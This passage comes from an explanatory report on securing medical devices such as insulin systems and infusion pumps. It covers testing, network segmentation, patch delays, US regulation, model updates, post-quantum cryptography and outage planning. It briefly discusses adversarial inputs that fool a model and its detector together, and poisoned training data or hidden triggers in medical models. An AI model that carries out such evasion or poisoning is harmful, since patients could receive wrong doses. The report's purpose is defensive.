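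The attackers in *ROAST* and *DSTAN-Med* had no access to the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who optimised against both the medical model and the detector might evade more of their defences. Even without such an attacker, ROAST caught 62 per cent of projected gradient descent attacks, slightly fewer than the 65 per cent caught after training on all patients with forged examples.

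### What adequate testing combines

Since each kind of test finds different problems, a manufacturer needs several. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Test | What testers do | What it might find in an insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Try to break in by any available route | A way to send readings without the secret key |
| Malformed-input test | Send broken or impossible messages | A message that crashes the receiver and stops automatic dosing |
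| Fault injection | Change values inside the running software | A dose that stays wrong after the fault ends |
| Adversarial test | Compute inputs that fool the model and the detector together | A slow false rise that neither one catches |
| Hardware-in-the-loop trial | Connect the real device to a simulated patient | An alarm or fallback mode that starts too late |

In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, a computer sends simulated glucose readings to a real pump by radio, measures how much insulin comes out, and calculates how the simulated patient responds. One of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues used has FDA approval for testing automated insulin systems before human trials. They also ran KnowSafe on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, where it took about 25 milliseconds to plan a correction. That is fast enough for a five-minute cycle, but the computer had 8 GB of memory, probably far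 more than most pumps have.

Testers should also run the system without an attack. In the 2021 study, 7.1 per cent of the hazards in one simulator began before the researchers injected any fault, so blaming every hazard on an attack would have overstated the danger of attacks.

Neither the FDA nor EU law sets a pass mark for attack detectors or robust training, and no standards body appears to have set an accepted one. A detection rate alone would be a poor pass mark, because a manufacturer could reach it by testing against a weak attack or by tolerating constant false alarms. For an insulin pump, a more useful standard would limit how often the strongest known attack pushes simulated patients' blood glucose below 54 mg/dL, and how many false alarms each real user receives in a month.

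## How are devices kept secure during years of use?

A hospital may use an infusion pump for ten years or more, and researchers can find new flaws in its software at any point. Fixes arrive slowly and stop when the manufacturer ends support. For much of the pump's life, the hospital has to protect it by controlling what can connect to it.

### Buying and installing a pump

A hospital has the most influence over a manufacturer before it buys. It can ask for the pump's software bill of materials (SBOM) and for a Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security, a standard form that covers topics such as whether the pump encrypts data and whether the hospital may install patches itself. Because the manufacturer fills in the form itself, a contract that sets a support period and a deadline for fixes gives the hospital more protection. The contract should also state who pays for patches,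 because hospitals told Claroty that patching is often an expensive extra.

The hospital needs an inventory that lists each pump's model, software version, network address and end-of-support date. Keeping it accurate is hard because pumps move between wards. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that a large hospital can have thousands of pumps and that missing one during a recall can endanger a patient.

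The best-known plan for connecting pumps is SP 1800-8, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2018. NIST built a model hospital network in a laboratory, using pumps from several manufacturers. It put the pumps on a separate network segment from office computers and guest Wi-Fi, with firewalls that let through only the traffic each segment needed. The firewalls let a pump connect to the server that holds its drug library, for example, but blocked a receptionist's computer from connecting to the pump.

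NIST's design also used digital certificates to identify devices on the wireless network. Rapid7 showed that a Wi-Fi password could be extracted from a discarded battery unit for Baxter's pumps. If every pump shares that password, a thief can use it to join the network. Giving each pump its own certificate lets the hospital revoke a stolen certificate and leave the other pumps working.

The design is eight years old and was never compulsory, but the University of Minnesota still recommends its basic approach of segmentation, firewall rules and monitoring for devices that a hospital cannot patch. Segmentation is weak against an attacker who takes over the pump server, because the firewall must let that server reach every pump.

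Monitoring works better on pumps than on office computers because a pump does few things. If a pump has contacted only one server for three years and then tries to reach an address abroad, something is probably wrong. This monitoring could have exposed the Contec monitor's unexpected connections. It would not detect a forged glucose reading sent by the usual route in the usual format.

### What the law asks of hospitals

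The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on health data security. It requires hospitals to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information, and to plan for emergencies. The rule protects information rather than devices, so it covers the patient data on a pump more clearly than it covers the pump's motor.

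In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their technology, divide their networks into segments and fix critical flaws within 15 days if a patch is available. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027 and changed the rule's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are only estimates and that the existing rule still applies.

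Cost is a major reason for the opposition. According to Coalfire, a security company, HHS received nearly 5,000 comments and estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. For now, segmenting the pump network is good practice but not an explicit HIPAA requirement.

HHS also supports a set of voluntary practices, and it can consider whether a hospital followed recognised practices when it sets a penalty. But the EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, notes in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the core documents date from 2023. It also objects that the proposed rule requires encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

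A separate US rule will require many organisations to report cyber incidents. CISA sent the final text to the White House on 1 October 2026. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) explains that the deadlines are fixed but the scope is not yet settled. The underlying law requires organisations to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. In the EU, the NIS2 directive already requires larger healthcare providers to manage cyber risks and to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

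### What patients at home can do

A patient at home can install updates when the app prompts for them, lock the phone and keep a fingerprick meter nearby. Most patients cannot set up a separate network for an insulin pump and should not be expected to read security advisories.

The advice to install updates promptly has exceptions. In February 2025 the FDA warned that people with diabetes could miss alerts on their phones, and that an operating system update was one possible cause. It advised them to check that their device's app worked with a new version of the operating system before installing it. Patients who delay an update to avoid missing alerts remain exposed to the old version's security flaws. Manufacturers can shorten the delay by testing their apps on early releases of each new version.

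Manufacturers should also assume that the phone may be compromised. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium worked on a phone-based diabetes assistant in 2008. In Zorz's interview, *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (2026), he says the first assumption he would now drop is that the phone can be trusted. He says theft is no longer the main threat, because dozens of other apps run on the same phone.

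### Why fixes take so long

Suppose someone finds a flaw in a network library inside a pump. The library's maintainers fix it and release a new version. The pump's manufacturer rebuilds its firmware with that version and tests whether the pump still delivers the right dose. The hospital tries the update on a few spare pumps, and then technicians have to find and update every other pump when no patient is attached to it.

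If a hospital has 3,000 pumps and manually updating each one takes 20 minutes, installation alone takes 1,000 hours. Two technicians working 40 hours a week on nothing else would need twelve and a half weeks. Wireless updates are much quicker, but staff still have to wait until each pump is idle.

Fixes to software libraries can also be slow to reach a release. According to the RSA Conference, a security industry event, a fix for the library libIEC61850 was public for 76 days before a release included it. DCMTK, a library for medical images, had a public fix but no numbered release containing it. In the meantime, anyone could read the corrected code, but product makers had not been told that the change was important for security.

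The patient-safety organisation ECRI, in *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020), advises hospitals not to patch a medical device unless the manufacturer has given specific guidance to do so. An ordinary Windows update could stop the software that controls a device. According to *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025), patching can also interrupt therapy, and many older devices cannot verify whether a patch is genuine.

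Each manufacturer has its own procedure for approving patches, and Claroty counted 360 such procedures in 2023. In the same research, 23 per cent of medical devices had at least one flaw that attackers were known to have exploited, though not necessarily in those devices.

Some manufacturers told Claroty that the FDA's lengthy approval process makes them reluctant to change a device. This is a weak excuse for withholding a security patch, because the FDA does not usually need to review changes that only strengthen security. The manufacturer still has to test the patch.

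Coordination problems may delay security patches more than technical ones do. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks over four years at two healthcare organisations. Coordination problems were the most prominent cause, and most delays occurred while staff were deploying the patch. That study covered general hospital software. *Patching Up*, by Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues, focused on connected medical devices and drew on 23 interviews at nine care organisations and three manufacturers.

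#### When support ends

Manufacturers eventually stop making patches, often while the pump still works. In January 2026 the FBI began a campaign recommending ten security measures, including retiring unsupported technology on a schedule (American Hospital Association, 2026). Replacing thousands of pumps is expensive, so hospitals often use compensating controls, such as stricter isolation, until they can afford new ones.

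A hospital can also completely disconnect an old pump from the network. Attackers can then no longer reach it through the network, but the pump also stops receiving new drug libraries automatically. If the pharmacy lowers a drug's maximum dose, staff have to update each disconnected pump by hand, and any pump they miss will still accept the old maximum. Whether disconnection makes patients safer depends on how often the library changes and how reliably staff update the pumps.

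### Where the 491 days came from

Officials and companies often claim that hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply a critical security update. The figure can be traced publicly to ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, but not to a published dataset.

Hodson (2026) repeated the number in a June report on a Siemens Healthineers project, citing *Operation Patchlight* (2025), an essay by the think tank IFP. The essay gives the number and refers readers to a 2024 ARPA-H presentation for statistics on healthcare security. ARPA-H's Jennifer Roberts had used the number at a conference in spring 2025. CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025) reports that she attributed it to industry data but does not name the company that collected the data.

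The figure's meaning has changed as it has been repeated. Roberts described the time from a patch becoming available to its deployment in hospitals. IFP and Hodson apply the figure to critical updates for hospital equipment. According to CyberScoop, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, applied it to patching a vulnerability in healthcare and compared it with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gives it as the average time "to patch software".

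The average time to patch also depends heavily on which pumps it includes. If nine pumps get a patch after 100 days and a tenth gets it after 4,000, the average is 490 days, but only 100 without the tenth pump. Pumps that never get the patch have no completion date, so leaving them out makes patching look faster than it is.

Healthcare organisations had fixed 57.4 per cent of the serious flaws found in tests by the security company Cobalt. For the flaws they fixed, the median time was 58 days. The half-life, which also takes account of flaws that remained open, was 244 days. The unfixed flaws explain much of the difference. These figures are not specific to medical devices, and they cover only organisations that chose to pay for testing.

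Another popular statistic has changed in a similar way as it has been repeated. IFP writes that 53 per cent of medical equipment in American hospitals contains critical vulnerabilities, and Hodson extends this to all hospital equipment. The number appears to come from a 2022 report by the security company Cynerio, which covered only connected devices, including non-medical ones such as cameras.

Patching in hospitals is slow and, according to ARPA-H's programme page, can take more than a year at scale. But the 491-day figure is too poorly documented to show how long a typical infusion pump stays vulnerable.

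### ARPA-H's attempt to speed up patching

In 2024, ARPA-H launched UPGRADE, a programme that aims to let hospitals secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months. ARPA-H announced that it would invest more than $50 million. It later committed up to $43 million to ten teams, according to its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*.

ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* divides the work of securing hospital devices into four areas. One group builds digital twins, which are software copies of the devices. Others use automated tools to look for flaws in the devices and to develop defences. A central platform estimates how each flaw and each fix would affect the hospital, then helps staff deploy the fix.

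The teams could test an update on a digital twin of a pump before any real pump receives it. The platform might show that the update blocks new drug libraries, or that Tuesday night is the best time to install it because few patients are on infusions. The twin is useful only if it behaves like the real pump, so the teams may need permission and technical information from manufacturers.

Siemens Healthineers leads one of the projects, which has a first-phase budget of $6.9 million. It plans to simulate how patients and staff move through a hospital to find the least disruptive time for each fix. The project focuses on imaging and laboratory equipment, so the results may not carry over to pumps, which are smaller and far more numerous.

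UPGRADE has published no results that show faster patching in a real hospital. The only public milestone appears to be a hackathon. Galois, one of the participants, reports that the ten teams connected their tools there and worked on problems modelled on hospitals. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* states that teams must meet performance targets in the first phase to reach the second. Publishing the teams' results against those targets would show whether the funding is effective.

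Automating fixes will not settle who is responsible for them. If a hospital installs an automatically written patch and the pump then gives the wrong dose, the manufacturer can reasonably object that it never approved that software. Fixes that leave the pump's software unchanged, such as a new firewall rule, avoid this problem and will probably be usable sooner.

### Updating a trained model

A machine-learning model can need an update even if nobody finds a flaw in its code, because patients, sensors and medical practice change. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission, because the FDA has already reviewed the plan.

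The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI, most recently reissued in August 2025, recommends that a company's plan describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If a change falls outside the plan or fails its tests, the company cannot release it under the plan.

The maker of a hypothetical chest patch that detects atrial fibrillation might want to retrain its model on new ECGs. It should first record where each ECG came from and who labelled it, because these records make a poisoned recording much easier to trace. It should then test the new model on patients whose data was not used in training and compare it with the current version. To pass, the new model might have to find at least 95 per cent of cases without raising more false alarms than the current one. The company should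 also repeat its evasion tests.

If the model passes, the company signs it and releases it to a small group first. The size of that group matters. Suppose the new model has a fault that makes it miss a dangerous rhythm in one wearer in 500 each week. The chance of seeing no such miss among n wearers in a week is

(499/500)ⁿ

With 100 wearers, the first week would probably look fine, because the chance of no misses is about 82 per cent. With 1,500 wearers, that chance falls to about 5 per cent, but someone would still have to notice the miss. The company could run the old model alongside the new one and have a specialist review the recordings on which they disagree. These checks would not reliably reveal a hidden trigger.

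The company should keep the previous model and the software that prepares data for it, in case it has to return to that version. Restoring the old model may not be enough for an insulin controller that adapts to each patient. If the controller learned from forged glucose readings, it also has to discard what it learned during the attack.

#### Is it an attack or ordinary drift?

When a model becomes less accurate, investigators can narrow down the cause by checking the model and its data separately. A fingerprint in the table is a short value calculated from the model file, and this value changes if anyone alters the file.

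| Check | Ordinary drift | Forged data | Altered model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the file's fingerprint with the released version | Same | Same | Different |
| Run old test recordings through the model | Usual answers | Usual answers | Answers may change |
| Compare the sensor's own log with what the model received | Same | Different if someone changed data on the way | Same |
| See who is affected | Often people with similar health or the same sensor | Often one person, site or account | Devices that received the altered file |

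These clues are not conclusive. A new batch of sensors can cause a sudden change that looks like an attack, and an attacker can imitate slow drift by making changes gradually. If someone fools the sensor itself, its log contains the same false readings that the model received. A poisoned model also passes the fingerprint check, so investigators would have to examine the training data too.

The company should finish these checks before it retrains the model. Retraining is the normal response to drift, but if the recent data is forged, the new model will learn from it. Investigators should also copy the logs from the device before anyone restarts or updates it.

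### When AI finds the flaws

AI systems now find software flaws faster than hospitals install fixes. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. Hospital executives wanted to take part, according to *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* in Becker's Hospital Review. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. The consultancy Clearwater reports that on 27 August more than 100 technology companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in a joint letter that hospitals and other critical services face a surge in AI-enabled attacks.

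The effect on a hospital follows from simple arithmetic. The average number of known but unfixed flaws in a device equals the number found each year multiplied by the years each one takes to fix. If researchers find two serious flaws a year in a pump and each fix takes 491 days, the average is

2 × 491 / 365 = 2.7

If AI raises the number of vulnerabilities found to ten a year, the average number unpatched at any time rises to 13.5. To bring that back down to 2.7, the hospital would have to install each fix within about 98 days.

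This exaggerates the extra work, since one update can fix many flaws, but it does not exaggerate the danger of delaying updates. Attackers can see from a published patch which code has changed, and AI can help them work out what flaw it fixed. The time between a patch's release and its installation is therefore becoming more dangerous, even if hospitals install patches as quickly as before.

Hospitals should usually patch systems exposed to the internet first, then the servers that control pumps, because a flaw in an isolated pump is still hard to reach even if it is discovered sooner. Faster discovery of flaws also gives criminals no new reason to change doses, since they already make money from ransomware.

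Defenders can also use AI to find and patch software flaws. AI systems did this with open-source software in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest. The organisers then offered another $1.4 million to teams that put their technology into real systems, including hospital ones, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Pump manufacturers would probably benefit most, because they can search for flaws before a pump goes on sale and fix them without interrupting anyone's treatment.

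### New doubts about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers.

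Nobody outside the small group that knows the details can tell which medical devices, if any, depend on the weakened algorithms. The announcement strengthens the case for moving to post-quantum methods, which hospitals would eventually have to do anyway, but it is not a reason to stop using a pump.

Medical devices are poorly prepared for post-quantum encryption, according to the security company Forescout, which examined more than 2.5 million devices on the networks of over 50 healthcare organisations. Only 6 per cent of connected medical devices used SSH software capable of supporting post-quantum methods, compared with 50 per cent of ordinary IT devices. This figure does not prove the conclusion of Coker (2026), in *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition*, that most medical devices cannot be upgraded. Some of the remaining 94 per cent might need only a software update.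 SSH is also a tool for managing equipment remotely, and a device may protect its patient data in another way. Pogorelec notes in *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026) that the 6 per cent includes devices whose software could support post-quantum methods, whether or not anyone has turned them on.

Forescout, which sells products for securing networks, emphasises that criminals can steal encrypted records now and decrypt them years later. This is a serious threat to medical histories. It matters much less for a pump's commands and the glucose readings behind them, because decrypting them later cannot change a dose already given.

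For pumps, the greater danger is a forged software update. Manufacturers commonly sign updates with public-key cryptography, the type most vulnerable to quantum computers. If an attacker could forge a manufacturer's signature, the pump would accept malicious software as genuine. A hospital buying a pump today should therefore ask whether the manufacturer can change both the key and the algorithm used to check signatures without replacing the pump.

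The link between a glucose sensor and a pump may need less work to protect against quantum computers. The authentication codes on each reading rely on a shared secret key, and quantum computers are expected to weaken such codes far less than public-key methods. The link may be most vulnerable during pairing, when the two devices agree on that key.

Post-quantum signatures are also larger than current ones. A signature commonly used today takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, takes 2,420. The extra size is trivial in an update of several megabytes but would be a burden on a tiny sensor that had to sign every reading. Manufacturers can avoid that burden by using the new signatures for updates and pairing, and authenticating readings with shared-key codes.

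### Working without the network

Every hospital needs a way to treat patients when its network fails, whether the cause is ransomware or a faulty update. Most infusion pumps can keep working without the network. Nurses enter the rate by hand from a paper order, and the pump can still check the dose against the drug library stored in its memory. However, the pump's settings are no longer compared electronically with the order, so a second nurse should check them for high-risk drugs.

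Monitoring patients takes more staff when the central station is down. If a ward has 24 bedside monitors and each takes one minute to check, checking them all every ten minutes requires 24 minutes of work in every ten, or at least three people doing nothing else. A hospital that has not planned for those extra staff will have to check less often or move the sickest patients closer together.

The plan should also cover the return to normal operation. Staff have to enter paper records of doses into the computer system before any software uses that history to recommend another dose. A prediction model that restarts with a six-hour gap in its data should show no score until it has enough new readings.

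Hospital IT staff interviewed by Healthcare Brew (2024) considered tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imaginary attack, as important as patching. These exercises can reveal that the only copy of the emergency phone list is on a locked server, but not whether nurses remember how to program a pump by hand. To test that, staff have to practise on real pumps with a simulated patient and the network disconnected.

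ARPA-H has funded CRASHCART, a portable kit that restores essential connections after a ransomware attack. Participants deployed it in a simulated attack on a hospital. ARPA-H's *Modern Cyber Defenses* says that the kit can restore care in minutes rather than days or weeks, but gives no measurements from a real attack.

Hospitals need outage plans that cover more than one or two days. Ireland's national health service took about four months to recover all its servers after criminals attacked it in May 2021. That year, ransomware also disrupted four hospitals in San Diego for about a month. Christian Dameff and colleagues found that ambulance arrivals rose by 35 per cent at two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked, and the median wait there increased from 21 to 31 minutes. A hospital that plans to send its patients elsewhere during an outage therefore needs to agree the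 plan with neighbouring hospitals, which may run short of staff, beds and pumps.
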